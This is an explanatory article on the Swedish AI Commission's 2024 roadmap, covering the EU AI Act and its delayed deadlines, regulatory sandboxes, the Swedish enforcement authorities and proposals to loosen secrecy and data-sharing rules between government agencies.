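# Sweden's AI Commission on regulation, the EU AI Act and AI risks

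## What was the AI Commission, and which rules was it writing about?

The AI Commission (AI-kommissionen) was a temporary committee that the Swedish government appointed on 7 December 2023 to propose policy on artificial intelligence. Its chair was Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former chief executive of the telecoms company Ericsson. On 26 November 2024 it delivered *The AI Commission's Roadmap for Sweden* (2024), a report with 75 proposals. Much of the roadmap concerns money, skills and computing power, but the Commission also took positions on EU regulation, Swedish secrecy law and the risks of AI, including existential risks.

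Swedish governments routinely appoint such committees to advise them before they legislate. The committee publishes its report in a numbered series, SOU, and the government then invites authorities, companies and organisations to send in written opinions, called consultation replies (remissvar). After that, the government decides what, if anything, to turn into a bill or a budget line.

### What the government asked for

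*AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), the printed Swedish edition of the roadmap (SOU 2025:12), includes the full terms of reference. The government wanted measures to strengthen the development and use of AI in Sweden "in a sustainable and safe way". The Swedish word for "safe", *säkert*, can also mean "secure", so the phrase covers protection both from harm caused by AI systems themselves and from hostile people who use them.

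The government gave the Commission an assignment in five parts: research, education and infrastructure; international rules; public administration; venture capital and innovation; and security and democracy. On public administration, it wanted proposals for how agencies could use more AI. On security and democracy, it told the Commission to "analyse and describe" how AI could help, and to use existing analyses to identify where Sweden needed more research. The government therefore requested proposals on the use of AI, but mostly description and research questions on its risks. The Commission could still go further, because the government had also given it a general instruction to make proposals that promote "competitive, safe and ethical" AI. The government also asked it to limit the regulatory burden on companies where possible and to take account of EU legislation, including the AI Act,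 which was still being negotiated.

### Who sat on it and how it worked

Ten members served under Svanberg. They included two professors, Fredrik Heintz and Sylvia Schwaag Serger, and an information security specialist, Anne-Marie Eklund Löwinder. The others included a head of digitalisation, an IT director, a head of public policy, a union president and an editor-in-chief. The committee then chose seven "high-level experts", including the chief executives of Ericsson and Volvo and the heads of the Swedish Tax Agency and the Swedish Social Insurance Agency. Thirteen more experts, mostly civil servants, joined in April 2024.

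Judging by titles, Jeanna Torslund, one of those thirteen, was the only lawyer on the whole list. The terms of reference invited the Commission to draft legislation where needed, but according to the Swedish Ministry of Finance's summary in *AI Commission has presented proposals to the Government*, it instead proposed new inquiries, assignments to agencies and funding commitments. The lack of lawyers may help to explain this, but haste is an equally good explanation.

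The Swedish AI Commission held five full-day meetings and 23 digital ones, plus more than 200 meetings with over 150 organisations. Such meetings are a good way to learn what people want and what annoys them, but less useful for finding out whether they are right. For example, the Commission wrote that Sweden tends to apply regulation more rigidly than many other EU countries, citing what various organisations had told it.

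The Swedish AI Commission had until 1 July 2025 to report, but it reported seven months early because it thought the political decisions were urgent. It wanted the government to adopt an AI strategy in spring 2025 and to fund the proposals in that spring's amending budget, which a July report would have missed. Because it reported early, its roadmap of November 2024 did not yet meet the requirement that Swedish committees assess the consequences of their proposals. The Commission added an impact assessment in February 2025, which it described as an overview, and estimated that all 75 proposals would cost 16.7 billion kronor over ten years.

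### The starting diagnosis

The Commission begins its case for urgency with Sweden's fall in the Global AI Index, from 17th place in 2023 to 25th in 2024, out of 83 countries. In the index, compiled by the British company Tortoise Media, Sweden ranked tenth within the EU, behind Finland and Denmark. It ranked 57th on government strategy, which the Commission called a crucial weakness.

The Commission conceded that no such ranking is perfect but judged the overall picture credible, which seems fair for its purposes. The index's seven areas are government strategy, development, infrastructure, commercialisation, research, talent and operating environment. The Commission proposed to use the same index to follow up on its roadmap, but a country could rise in the ranking without becoming any better at preventing harm from AI.

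The Commission called a passive and reactive approach "the worst and most risky option" because it would leave Sweden's future in the hands of others. According to its impact assessment, agencies and companies would continue to make decisions about AI separately, small municipalities would lack the means to adopt it, and a population that knew little about AI would be more exposed to malicious use. To show the potential economic loss, the Commission cited a consultancy's estimate, commissioned by Google, that full adoption of generative AI could raise Sweden's annual GDP by about 9 per cent within ten years, compared with 2 per cent if adoption is slow. The Commission admitted that it could not say how closely its own proposals matched the study's assumptions.

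This is a sound argument against doing nothing, but it does much less to settle how strict the rules should be. A government that writes and enforces strict rules is also following the Commission's advice to act.

### The AI Act

The most important of those laws is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the roadmap's English version calls the AI Regulation. It applies directly in every member state and sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. The European Commission's page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk.

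The Act bans nine uses that it classes as an unacceptable risk, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses are legal under conditions. They include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as safety components in products such as surgical robots. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, control the quality of the data, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties. People should know that they are talking to a machine, and suppliers must mark AI-generated images, sound and text. All other uses count as minimal risk, and the Act leaves them mostly unregulated.

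General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fit badly into this scheme because one model can have many uses. The Act therefore sets separate duties for the companies that develop them. They must document the model, inform the firms that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

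Enforcement follows the same split. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the European Commission, through its AI Office, has sole competence over general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU also widened the AI Office's sole competence over systems that companies build on models from their own corporate group, with some exceptions. A Swedish authority thus supervises a recruitment tool that a Swedish firm builds on an unrelated company's model, while the AI Office normally supervises a chatbot made by the developer of its underlying model.

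Each member state must name the authorities that will enforce the Act and ensure, alone or with other states, that at least one regulatory sandbox exists. In a regulatory sandbox, an authority lets a company develop and test a new AI system for a limited time, under supervision and according to an agreed plan.

The EU has postponed some of the Act's deadlines since the AI Commission wrote its report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of simplifications, and the part on AI became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for many high-risk systems would have started to apply. The EU said it delayed these rules mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities. The Future of Privacy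 Forum notes in its *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) that the omnibus did not change the Act's general starting date. The law firm VdA lists the deadline for national sandboxes among the postponements.

| Part of the AI Act | Date in the roadmap | Date as the law stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the original eight practices | Six months after 1 August 2024 | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Not yet in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
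| Duties for general-purpose models | Twelve months after 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 |
| Member states name their authorities | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026, as part of "the majority" of rules | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety law covers | No separate date | 2 August 2028 |
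| National sandbox in operation | No date | 2 August 2027 |

The roadmap's dates were correct when the Commission published them, but the rules for recruitment and credit scoring have since been delayed by sixteen months. Systems already on the market are exempt from the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. That deadline may matter more than any date in the table, because the roadmap is so concerned with AI in the public sector.

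The Commission reported that people often describe AI regulation, particularly the AI Act and the GDPR, as perhaps the biggest barrier to innovation. In November 2024, no obligations under the AI Act applied yet, and the high-risk rules still do not. Any burden the Act placed on Swedish companies at that point came from uncertainty and preparation. That burden can be real, but nobody had any experience of complying with the Act.

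### The GDPR

Swedish organisations already had years of experience with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Under the regulation, an organisation may use information about identifiable people only if it has a legal ground and a specific purpose. It must also use no more data than it needs and respect those people's rights, such as the right to see what information it holds about them. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) supervises compliance.

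The AI Act does not replace any of this. A hospital that trains a diagnostic system on patient records has to satisfy both laws. The AI Act makes only narrow exceptions, one of which lets developers use sensitive data to find and correct bias under strict conditions. The simplification package of November 2025 has a separate part on data protection, which the European Parliament was still working on in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a news item on the omnibus deal. Public bodies in Sweden must also follow the Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act (OSL), which governs what they may disclose, even to one another.

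### What the Commission left to others

In September 2024, while the Commission was still at work, the government appointed a separate inquiry into how Swedish law should adapt to the AI Act. It was to propose which Swedish authorities should get tasks under the Act and which Swedish laws needed amending. The roadmap's English version mistranslates the Swedish *uppgifter*, which can mean either "tasks" or "information", and so has the inquiry propose which authorities "should receive information". According to the translator's note, the translation relied on AI and machine translation with fairly minimal human editing, so the Swedish text is more reliable where exact wording matters.

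The Commission stayed within its remit. It proposed more money for IMY to run sandboxes for businesses, but added in a note that it was not responsible for choosing who should run the sandbox under the AI Act. The roadmap therefore contains a good deal about the burden of the AI Act and almost nothing about how Sweden would enforce it.

EU member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the Swedish government gave its inquiry until 30 September 2025 to propose them. The inquiry's report, SOU 2025:101, was open for comment until 23 February 2026, according to the Government Offices of Sweden's *Action plan for Sweden’s AI Strategy*.

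### Timeline

- 7 December 2023: the government appoints the AI Commission.
- September 2024: the government appoints the AI Act inquiry.
- 26 November 2024: the Commission delivers the roadmap.
- February 2025: the Commission completes SOU 2025:12, which adds the impact assessment.
- March to June 2025: the government holds its consultation on the roadmap. In June the industry association TechSverige, in *The government has received the roadmap and consultation responses* (2025), calls on it to move from words to action.
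- September 2025: the government puts money for several of the proposals into its 2026 budget, as the organisation AI Sweden reports in *Government's AI investments mark a first step* (2025).
- 20 February 2026: the government presents its national AI strategy, on the date that AI Sweden (2026) gives, with an action plan as an annex. In *Sweden’s AI Strategy* (2026) the government names the roadmap as one of two documents behind the strategy, sets the aim of a place among the world's top ten AI nations and promises a yearly review. The Commission had asked for a strategy by spring 2025.

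## What did the roadmap want done about the EU AI Act and regulatory sandboxes?

The Swedish AI Commission accepted the AI Act and did not propose that the EU repeal or postpone any part of it. It gave two reasons for wanting common rules. The first is that rules help people trust and accept AI. The Commission expected the Act's transparency and traceability requirements to help citizens understand decisions that public authorities make with AI. The second is the single market, where a company that faces one EU law instead of 27 national ones has less reason to skip Europe and set up directly in the United States.

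The Commission complained in its roadmap that companies do not understand the rules. It called the need for "effective and understandable regulation" one of the clearest messages from its meetings with industry, and it named the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU's Data Act as hard to interpret. It cited Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, in which more than 60 per cent of EU businesses describe regulation as a barrier to investment. That figure covers all kinds of regulation, so it is weak evidence about AI law. The rest of the evidence is testimony from companies.

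### More influence in Brussels

The Commission wanted Swedish negotiators to argue generally in the EU that regulation must not hamper European competitiveness "unless there are very strong reasons". It also wanted them to resist unnecessary burdens and press for uniform application of EU rules, above all the GDPR, in all member states. The test for new rules is strict, but the Commission did not explain which reasons would be strong enough. The AI Act exists to protect safety and fundamental rights, which are presumably strong reasons, but the roadmap does not help negotiators decide whether a particular duty justifies the burden it imposes.

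The roadmap's advice on how to influence EU rules is more useful. The AI Commission wanted the government to form its views early and present them to the European Commission before any formal proposal. It also wanted more Swedes working in the EU institutions, including the new AI Office, and proposed central funding for secondments, rising to 10 million kronor a year. At present, the unit that lends an official pays for the secondment, which discourages lending.

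According to the roadmap, Swedes hold 2.0 per cent of European Commission posts, against the 2.7 per cent that Sweden's population would justify. Sweden has a little under 2.4 per cent of the EU's population, so the gap is about half as large as the AI Commission thought. Many people had told the AI Commission that Sweden has too little influence in the EU, but it admitted that evidence for this was hard to find, and it cited University of Gothenburg research which found that other countries like to cooperate with Swedish negotiators.

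The Commission proposed 15 million kronor a year for technical attachés in leading AI countries outside the EU. The attachés would build partnerships and try to reduce the risk that foreign companies launch their AI products late in Europe, or not at all.

### Do the delayed launches show what the Commission thought they showed?

The Commission described AI as a chain of five steps, from basic research through chips and large models to the everyday use of AI tools, and argued that the last steps create the most value. A small country can compete in those steps without building its own frontier models, but only if it can buy models from others. Most of the tools are American, so the Commission worried about late launches. It wanted Swedish users to get new tools as early as anyone else and warned that even a six-month delay could hurt companies badly.

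It gave two examples. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not launch its latest multimodal model, which handles images and sound as well as text, in Europe. According to the Commission, Google launched Gemini everywhere except the EU in December 2023.

Meta did blame regulation, telling the news site Axios that the reason was "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". But Axios reported that Meta's difficulty was with training models on European users' data under the GDPR, not with the AI Act. A month earlier, Meta had paused its plan to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish data protection authority asked it to. The Commission gave no reason for Google's decision. Google announced Gemini two days before EU negotiators reached their political agreement on the AI Act, so there was no final text to comply with yet. It brought the model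 to its European chatbot users in early February 2024.

No duty under the AI Act applied in either case, because the duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. A future law can deter companies that plan ahead, but a company that feared the Act had a reason to launch early, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The examples therefore support the narrower claim that EU data protection law can delay AI products. The Commission was right to count such delays as a drawback, but it did not name a Swedish company that had lost business because of one, and the wait for Gemini lasted about two months.

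The Commission also drew a second, weaker argument from the launches. It wrote in the roadmap's introduction that many Swedish companies see differences in how countries apply EU rules as a trade barrier, and that American technology companies' decisions to delay or withhold models illustrate this. But these companies held their models back from the whole EU. If the problem had been that some countries applied the rules more strictly than others, the companies would probably have launched in the lenient countries and delayed only in the strict ones.

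The Commission's argument could be defended on the grounds that a company may fear an objection from any one of 27 authorities and may find it impractical to withdraw a product from a single country, so it delays the release across the EU. In spring 2023 the Italian data protection authority had acted alone to block ChatGPT for a month, which would have been a better example than either of the Commission's. But even that example would not tell us much about Sweden, because Ireland's authority takes the lead on the GDPR for both Meta and Google, and the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Swedes would hardly have got either model sooner if Swedish authorities had read the rules more generously.

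The wish for simultaneous launches has another problem, which the Commission did not discuss. A company that withholds a product and blames a law may be reporting a real obstacle, or it may be pressuring the people who write the law. A government that treats every delay as a sign of bad regulation makes it easier for companies to apply that pressure.

### What did it want from sandboxes?

The Commission's practical answer to legal uncertainty was to let companies ask the regulator. IMY has run a regulatory sandbox since autumn 2022, and the Commission wanted to enlarge it in two ways:

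- **For companies:** 8 million kronor a year for a larger sandbox and for guidance on the GDPR. IMY would tell an individual company within four weeks whether its AI solution fits the data protection rules. The answer would not be binding.
- **For public bodies:** another 8 million kronor a year for a separate track, tied to a shared AI infrastructure for the public sector that the Commission called the AI Workshop.

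Over ten years the two come to 160 million kronor, or about 1 per cent of what all 75 proposals would cost.

The Commission expected sandboxes to help companies follow the rules that already apply to them, and to let the authority learn about new technology early enough to regulate it better. For the second benefit, it cited a study of the British sandbox for financial technology.

In its sandbox, IMY picks a project, works through the legal questions with the participants over some months, and publishes its reasoning so that others can use it. The Commission described sandboxes as places where companies develop and train AI tools in a confined and secure environment. IMY does not provide computers or test data, or exempt anyone from the GDPR, so the word "sandbox" is a little misleading for what it does.

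Its first project involved Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, two public healthcare providers in western Sweden that wanted to train a shared AI model without pooling their patient records. They planned to use federated learning, in which each provider trains the model on its own records and then sends only the updated model to the other. But a model can sometimes reveal details of the records it was trained on, so sending it might itself amount to disclosing patient data. IMY and the providers worked on such questions from autumn 2022, and IMY published its report in March 2023.

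That project took months, so the promise of an answer within four weeks looks optimistic. IMY could answer simple questions that fast, and many small companies probably have simple questions. In a hard case, a quick answer would have to be vague or cautious, and a cautious answer from the supervisory authority might discourage the experiments the Commission wanted. A company also could not rely on the answer fully, because it would not bind a court. Still, eight million kronor a year would be a modest price for testing the idea, and the public reports help people who never took part.

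The AI Act sandbox differs from IMY's. It mainly concerns the AI Act, which bars authorities from fining participants for breaking the Act during the work if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. IMY's sandbox offers no such protection. The Commission asked the government to give an appropriate authority the task of setting up the AI Act sandbox "as soon as possible", but attached no separate cost to it.

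### What did the AI Act inquiry propose?

The inquiry delivered its report, SOU 2025:101, on 6 October 2025. The responsible minister, Slottner (2025), said in *Överlämning av utredningen om AI-förordningen* that its guiding principle was to propose only necessary regulation. The inquiry proposed a short law and an ordinance to supplement the AI Act. Eleven authorities would supervise the market, led by the Swedish Post and Telecom Authority (PTS).

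TechSverige's *En lättnadens suck inför nya AI-regler* ("A sigh of relief ahead of new AI rules", 2025) welcomed both choices. The association thought it particularly important that Sweden not go further than the Act requires, since special Swedish rules would add to the burden on companies and split the internal market. The AI Commission's demand for uniform rules implies the same. But the Act largely prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, so the inquiry had less freedom here than TechSverige's relief suggests. A short law also cannot fix the rigidity that companies had complained of to the Commission, because their complaint was about how Swedish authorities apply EU rules, and authorities can apply a short law rigidly too.

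The Act lets each country decide whether authorities can fine public bodies. The inquiry took the stricter option and proposed allowing such fines up to a ceiling, with an exception for the judicial work of the courts. Supervisors could issue orders, formal remarks and fines to both companies and public bodies. These powers over public bodies matter because the AI Commission wanted public agencies to use AI much more.

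The inquiry proposed that PTS run the sandbox and bring in other authorities when a project touched their areas. It also proposed new secrecy rules. Without them, a company that showed PTS the design of an unreleased product would risk revealing it to competitors, because documents held by a Swedish authority are public unless a law makes them secret.

In its consultation reply, AI Sweden (2026) welcomed the sandbox rules but asked for coordinated guidance on what information may be exchanged and what must be kept secret. It also stressed that the supervising authorities need people with technical and practical knowledge of AI. PTS argued that the proposed powers would not let it set fees for market surveillance.

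The inquiry wanted Swedish penalty provisions to refer to the AI Act's original wording, and other references to follow the Act as the EU amends it. Region Dalarna (2026) supported the fixed wording for penalties because it keeps the rules stable. The Swedish Bar Association, Advokatsamfundet, agreed that penalties need a clear and predictable basis in law, but warned of long-term risks because the Act was expected to change. The EU amended the Act within months, in July 2026, adding the ban on AI-made sexual images. A Swedish law written as the inquiry proposed would not allow fines for breaking that ban until parliament updated the law.

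### What is in place now?

The inquiry intended its supplementary law to apply from 2 August 2026, as the law firm Setterwalls (2025) notes. On 4 June 2026 the government instead assigned tasks to five authorities directly by decision, which was quicker. Regeringen's *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen* (2026) divides the work as follows.

| Authority | Main tasks under the AI Act |
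|---|---|
| PTS | Critical infrastructure, education, recruitment, public benefits, emergency calls and radio equipment; most transparency duties; contact point; the AI Act sandbox |
| IMY | Biometrics, law enforcement, migration, courts and democratic processes; some credit scoring; the banned uses that PTS and Finansinspektionen do not cover |
| Finansinspektionen (financial supervision) | Credit scoring within its remit; pricing of life and health insurance |
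| Läkemedelsverket (medical products) | Medical devices, and the bodies that assess them |
| Swedac (accreditation) | Other bodies that assess whether AI systems meet the rules |

The decision came ten months after the EU's deadline for naming authorities. It leaves out seven of the eleven supervisors the inquiry proposed, including those for machinery, toys and lifts. This does little harm for now because the high-risk rules for such products do not apply until August 2028.

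PTS now has the task of setting up the sandbox, more than eighteen months after the Commission asked for one as soon as possible. The EU has postponed its deadline, so PTS has until August 2027. The government also listed an AI sandbox among the investments in its 2026 budget, and its February 2026 action plan includes a sandbox for public administration, which is close to the public track the Commission proposed.

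Public agencies have already tried a regulatory sandbox. *AI-regulatorisk sandlåda* (2026), a report from eSam, a cooperation body for Swedish agencies, describes a pilot in which the participants found the AI Act manageable. They concluded that many of its rules are about keeping order and documenting one's systems. They expected more administration, especially for high-risk systems, but thought agencies should concentrate on good routines rather than on changing their technology. Agencies are more used to paperwork than a five-person start-up is, so the finding does not refute the companies' complaints, but it does suggest that some of the fear comes from unfamiliarity, which guidance can reduce.

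Political criticism of the Act has gone further than the Commission did. Ulf Kristersson, as prime minister, called the Act "confusing" (Wiklund, 2026, *Så påverkas du*), and in June 2025 he asked the EU to pause it.

The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI-lagen träder i kraft* that chatbots must now make clear that they are not human, and that companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 15 million euros. The Act sets that ceiling but leaves each member state to write the rules for imposing fines. The June decision contains no such rules, and under the Swedish constitution the government cannot create penalties for companies by giving an agency an assignment. Swedish authorities therefore need a supplementary law before they can impose fines. The assignment runs until 31 December 2026, after which the five authorities need either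 an extension or a permanent legal basis to continue.

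## How did the roadmap propose to change the rules on secrecy, personal data and data sharing?

The Swedish AI Commission wanted Sweden to strike a partly new balance between privacy and data sharing. It argued that strict rules on sharing blocked few opportunities before AI took off, because authorities could do little with large collections of each other's records. The same rules now block many more opportunities, so the Commission concluded that the law should make data more accessible.

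This argument is incomplete, because AI also makes data sharing more intrusive. A model can combine unremarkable details from several registers and infer things about people that they never told any authority. If sharing has become both more useful and more intrusive, it is not obvious whether the rules should be loosened or tightened.

The rule of secrecy between authorities dates from the Secrecy Act of 1980, and the government that proposed it already conceded that it hampered cooperation too much and needed another look. The government recalled this in its September 2026 terms of reference for a new inquiry, Regeringen's *Avskaffad sekretess mellan myndigheter och förbättrade möjligheter till informationsutbyte mellan myndigheter* (2026). A better reason to reopen the question is that privacy has more protection now than in 1980. The GDPR governs most of what authorities do with personal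 data, and an agency can restrict which employees see a record and log what those employees do with it.

### Reversing the secrecy rule

Under the OSL, an authority may not pass secret information to another authority, or even to an independent branch of itself, unless a provision lifts the secrecy. The Commission called the many such provisions a patchwork that is hard to interpret. It also complained that they often allow sharing only in individual cases, while many uses of AI need routine transfers of large amounts of data.

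The Commission therefore asked the government to investigate reversing the rule, so that authorities could freely share information about people's personal and economic circumstances with each other and secrecy would be the exception. The proposal would not change secrecy that protects public interests, such as national security, or secrecy towards the general public.

A separate inquiry had reached the same view two months earlier, in SOU 2024:63, but its mandate did not let it propose a reversal. It instead proposed a broad new exception, which the government took up in a bill, Regeringen's *Ökat informationsutbyte mellan myndigheter* (2025). The exception has been in force since 1 December 2025 as chapter 10, section 15a of the OSL. It lets an authority give another authority secret information about individuals when this is needed to prevent, detect or investigate crime, incorrect payments,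 or cheating and breaches of rules. The authority must refuse if the interest behind the secrecy outweighs the interest in disclosure. The exception does not cover some kinds of secrecy, including those for healthcare and official statistics.

### A fraud-detection model under three sets of rules

Suppose a benefits agency wants to train a model to spot fraudulent claims, and to do so it needs a licensing agency's secret records on 200,000 people, nearly all of them honest.

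In 2024, the OSL let the licensing agency disclose what was necessary for its own work, but the model would serve the benefits agency. A general clause also allowed disclosure if the need for it obviously outweighed the secrecy. Lawmakers meant this clause for situations they had not foreseen, and its test is hard to meet for 200,000 people whom nobody suspects of anything. The remaining route was a law that obliged the licensing agency to hand over this kind of data. Several such laws existed, including one from July 2024 on incorrect welfare payments, but they covered only certain agencies and needs. If none applied, the licensing agency almost certainly could not share the data.

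Under the exception from SOU 2024:63, the licensing agency could probably share its records with the benefits agency, because preventing incorrect payments is a listed purpose and there is a presumption in favour of disclosure. The licensing agency would not have to assess 200,000 people one by one, because it could judge the records as a category and agree to regular transfers. If the benefits agency asked for records that the exception covers, the licensing agency would have to hand them over unless this would disrupt its work.

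It is not certain that all the records would count as "needed", since most of them concern honest people. But a model cannot learn to tell fraud from honest claims without examples of both, and the inquiry expected its rule to help authorities develop AI models. The rule would not cover data for a model that predicts how long a case will take, because efficiency is not a listed purpose.

If the OSL were reversed, secrecy would no longer block either model unless parliament made an exception for the records concerned. But the GDPR would still apply, so each transfer would need a legal ground and a purpose compatible with the one for which the licensing agency collected the data.

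The Commission did not discuss one difficulty with the reversal. When the Swedish parliament writes an exception to secrecy, it decides that the new use of the data is acceptable, and the exception often serves as the legal ground that the GDPR requires for the transfer. If parliament abolished secrecy between authorities, the exceptions would lose their function. The government warned that authorities might then lack support in data protection law for sharing information that was no longer secret. Reversing the rule without further changes could thus leave the benefits agency worse off than it is today. Parliament would have to write new rules on when authorities may share personal data, and those could resemble the exceptions they replaced.

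A reversal could also make some information public. Secrecy rules vary between authorities, so a record can lose its protection when it is shared. The Swedish Companies Registration Office, for example, told the government that it has almost no means of keeping information about individuals secret. Parliament could let the secrecy follow the record or require a balancing test before each transfer, but either would bring back some of the complexity the Commission wanted to remove.

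### Who supported more sharing, and who objected?

In the consultation on SOU 2024:63, a majority of those who commented supported the new exception or had no objection. Some, including the police, the Tax Agency, the Social Insurance Agency and Uppsala municipality, wanted the government to consider going further and abolishing secrecy between authorities. In *Ökat informationsutbyte mellan myndigheter* (2024), SKR, Sweden's association of municipalities and regions, welcomed a general exception. Svensk Försäkring, which represents the insurance industry, also approved in its own *Ökat informationsutbyte mellan myndigheter* (2024), but complained that the inquiry had ignored private companies' need for information from authorities.

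The critics included IMY, the Parliamentary Ombudsmen, the Chancellor of Justice, the city of Gothenburg and the trade union Akademikerförbundet SSR. They expected authorities to exchange personal data on a large scale, which would increase the risk of intrusion into people's privacy. IMY wanted the presumption reversed, so that an authority would disclose information only when the need for it outweighed privacy. The financial supervisor and the competition authority worried that people and companies would tell them less if the information could be passed on.

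The Council on Legislation, a body of senior judges who review draft laws, asked for concrete examples of cases where existing rules had stopped an authority from getting information it needed, and asked why narrower exceptions would not be enough. The government pointed to double funding from EU programmes and to the Tax Agency, which held information that others needed but could not always share it without being asked. It argued that adding more narrow exceptions would make a confusing law worse. But it admitted that the inquiry had not fully established whether authorities failed to share information because the law forbade it or because they did not use the options they already had.

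That admission also weakens the case for a reversal. If part of the problem is that officials find the rules confusing, Sweden needs simpler rules, but not necessarily much more permissive ones. A reversal would make the rules both simpler and more permissive, and evidence of confusion supports only the simplification.

On 3 September 2026 the government appointed an inquiry to consider the reversal. Its final report is due on 15 June 2029, more than four and a half years after the roadmap. The government justified the inquiry by pointing to the need for efficient administration and for action against fraud and crime. It also cited SOU 2024:63 and an earlier request from the Social Insurance Agency. The Commission was one of several bodies calling for the change, and it is hard to say how much difference it made.

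### Healthcare and the precision-medicine case

The Commission asked the government to consider extending the exception in SOU 2024:63 to healthcare, for example where this would help doctors make diagnoses. The extension would need a new, medical purpose, because all the purposes in section 15a concern crime, payments and rule-breaking. Deleting the section's healthcare exemption would open patient records to fraud investigators without helping doctors.

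The roadmap's main example is precision medicine, in which doctors analyse a patient's genes and choose a treatment to match. Suppose a doctor is treating a woman whose tumour has a rare mutation, and wants to know how earlier patients with the same mutation responded to a drug. The Patient Data Act of 2008 is written for staff who use a patient's record to care for that patient, and does not expressly allow a doctor to open one patient's record to treat another. If the earlier patients were treated in another region, secrecy between the regions is a further barrier. The doctor may analyse the woman's own genes, and Swedish hospitals already do this to some extent, but the Swedish AI Commission says there is no legal basis for comparing her data with other patients'.

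This is the most convincing example in the Commission's chapter on data, because the benefit to patients is concrete and the rule in the way was written before the treatment existed. But it is a poor argument for reversing the OSL as a whole. A reversal would lower the barrier between regions but leave the Patient Data Act unchanged. A narrow change to both laws could solve the doctor's problem without giving the Tax Agency access to patients' genetic data.

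Federated learning, which IMY examined in its first sandbox project, does not help a doctor who needs to look at individual cases. Genetic data is hard to anonymise and reveals information about a patient's relatives, so even a narrow change would need safeguards.

So far the law has not moved in the direction the Commission wanted. Healthcare secrecy remains outside section 15a, although the government called it especially relevant for the inquiry that reports in 2029. In September 2026 the government proposed a new law on health data registers, which central agencies keep for analysis and research. This is a separate issue from a doctor's access to another patient's record. Guidance might help in the meantime. In *Slutredovisning uppdrag till EHM och IMY*, the eHealth Agency and IMY concluded that the state needs to develop and expand its legal advice on health data.

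### One law instead of many register laws

Besides the GDPR and the OSL, many Swedish authorities have their own laws and ordinances on personal data, known as register laws. These often list the kinds of data an authority may process and state exactly what it may use data for. Many of these rules are in acts of parliament, so an authority that needs a new kind of data may have to wait for parliament to amend the law.

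The Commission proposed that the government first modernise the register laws of all authorities, making them less detailed and moving more of the rules into ordinances, which the government can change by itself. An inquiry would then work out how a single framework law could replace the register laws.

The complaint about slowness is fair, but requiring parliament to approve each new kind of data means that someone outside the agency considers whether the agency should have it. The Commission accepted that the constitution requires some of these rules to be in acts of parliament, because it protects people against significant intrusions such as surveillance. A framework law would also have to be general enough to suit very different authorities, which would leave more to each agency's lawyers. If Swedish officials are as cautious as the Commission believed, they may do less under a vague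 permission than under a precise one. However, a framework law could supply the legal ground for sharing that a reversed OSL would lack, so the two proposals make more sense together.

The government has mostly continued agency by agency. In March 2026 it ordered a review of the police's data rules. Regeringen's *En modern och ändamålsenlig dataskyddsreglering för Skatteverkets och Tullverkets brottsbekämpande verksamheter* sets out terms for a similar review of the rules for law enforcement at the Tax Agency and Customs. Regeringen's *Förbättrade möjligheter att behandla personuppgifter för att motverka felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026) describes another inquiry, appointed in July 2026, to give authorities more room to use personal data against incorrect payments and to consider simpler rules for some of those authorities. This could matter to the benefits agency, which needs permission both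 to receive the records for its fraud model and to process them. These assignments resemble the Commission's first step, but none is for a general framework law.

### Does Sweden read the GDPR more strictly than other countries?

The Commission said it had heard this in many meetings. It also cited the Draghi report's finding that uneven application of the GDPR across the EU is an obstacle to AI. But that finding does not show that Sweden is one of the countries that apply it more strictly.

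The Commission proposed a government inquiry into whether Swedish courts and authorities interpret the GDPR more restrictively than others do, and if so how. The inquiry would also examine whether changes to Swedish law could make it easier to share personal data while keeping strong privacy protection.

The meetings are weak evidence because most Swedish organisations deal mainly with Swedish authorities and know other countries' practice only second-hand. Multinational companies can compare countries, but they also have an interest in complaining. A proper test would put the same case to several national authorities or compare their decisions on similar facts. Counting fines would not be enough, because authorities that rarely issue fines can still discourage people through cautious advice.

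Swedish law may also explain what the Commission heard, at least from public bodies, which must follow the OSL and Swedish register laws as well as the GDPR. In the survey behind SOU 2024:63, a majority of the authorities that answered blamed the secrecy rules for poor information sharing, and many found those rules especially hard to apply in combination with data protection law. Regeringen's *Ytterligare steg mot ett ökat informationsutbyte mellan myndigheter* (2026), a draft bill from June 2026, also describes this combination as an obstacle. A Swedish hospital may therefore be less free than one abroad even if no one in Sweden has read the GDPR strictly. The precision-medicine case fits this explanation, since the obstacles the Commission describes there come from Swedish law.

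Register laws do not explain the complaints from private companies, which mostly don't have to follow them. Sweden is also lenient with some companies. For years it has let people-search websites obtain a publication certificate, which gives them constitutional protection and exempts them from most of the GDPR, so anyone can look up a stranger's age and home address.

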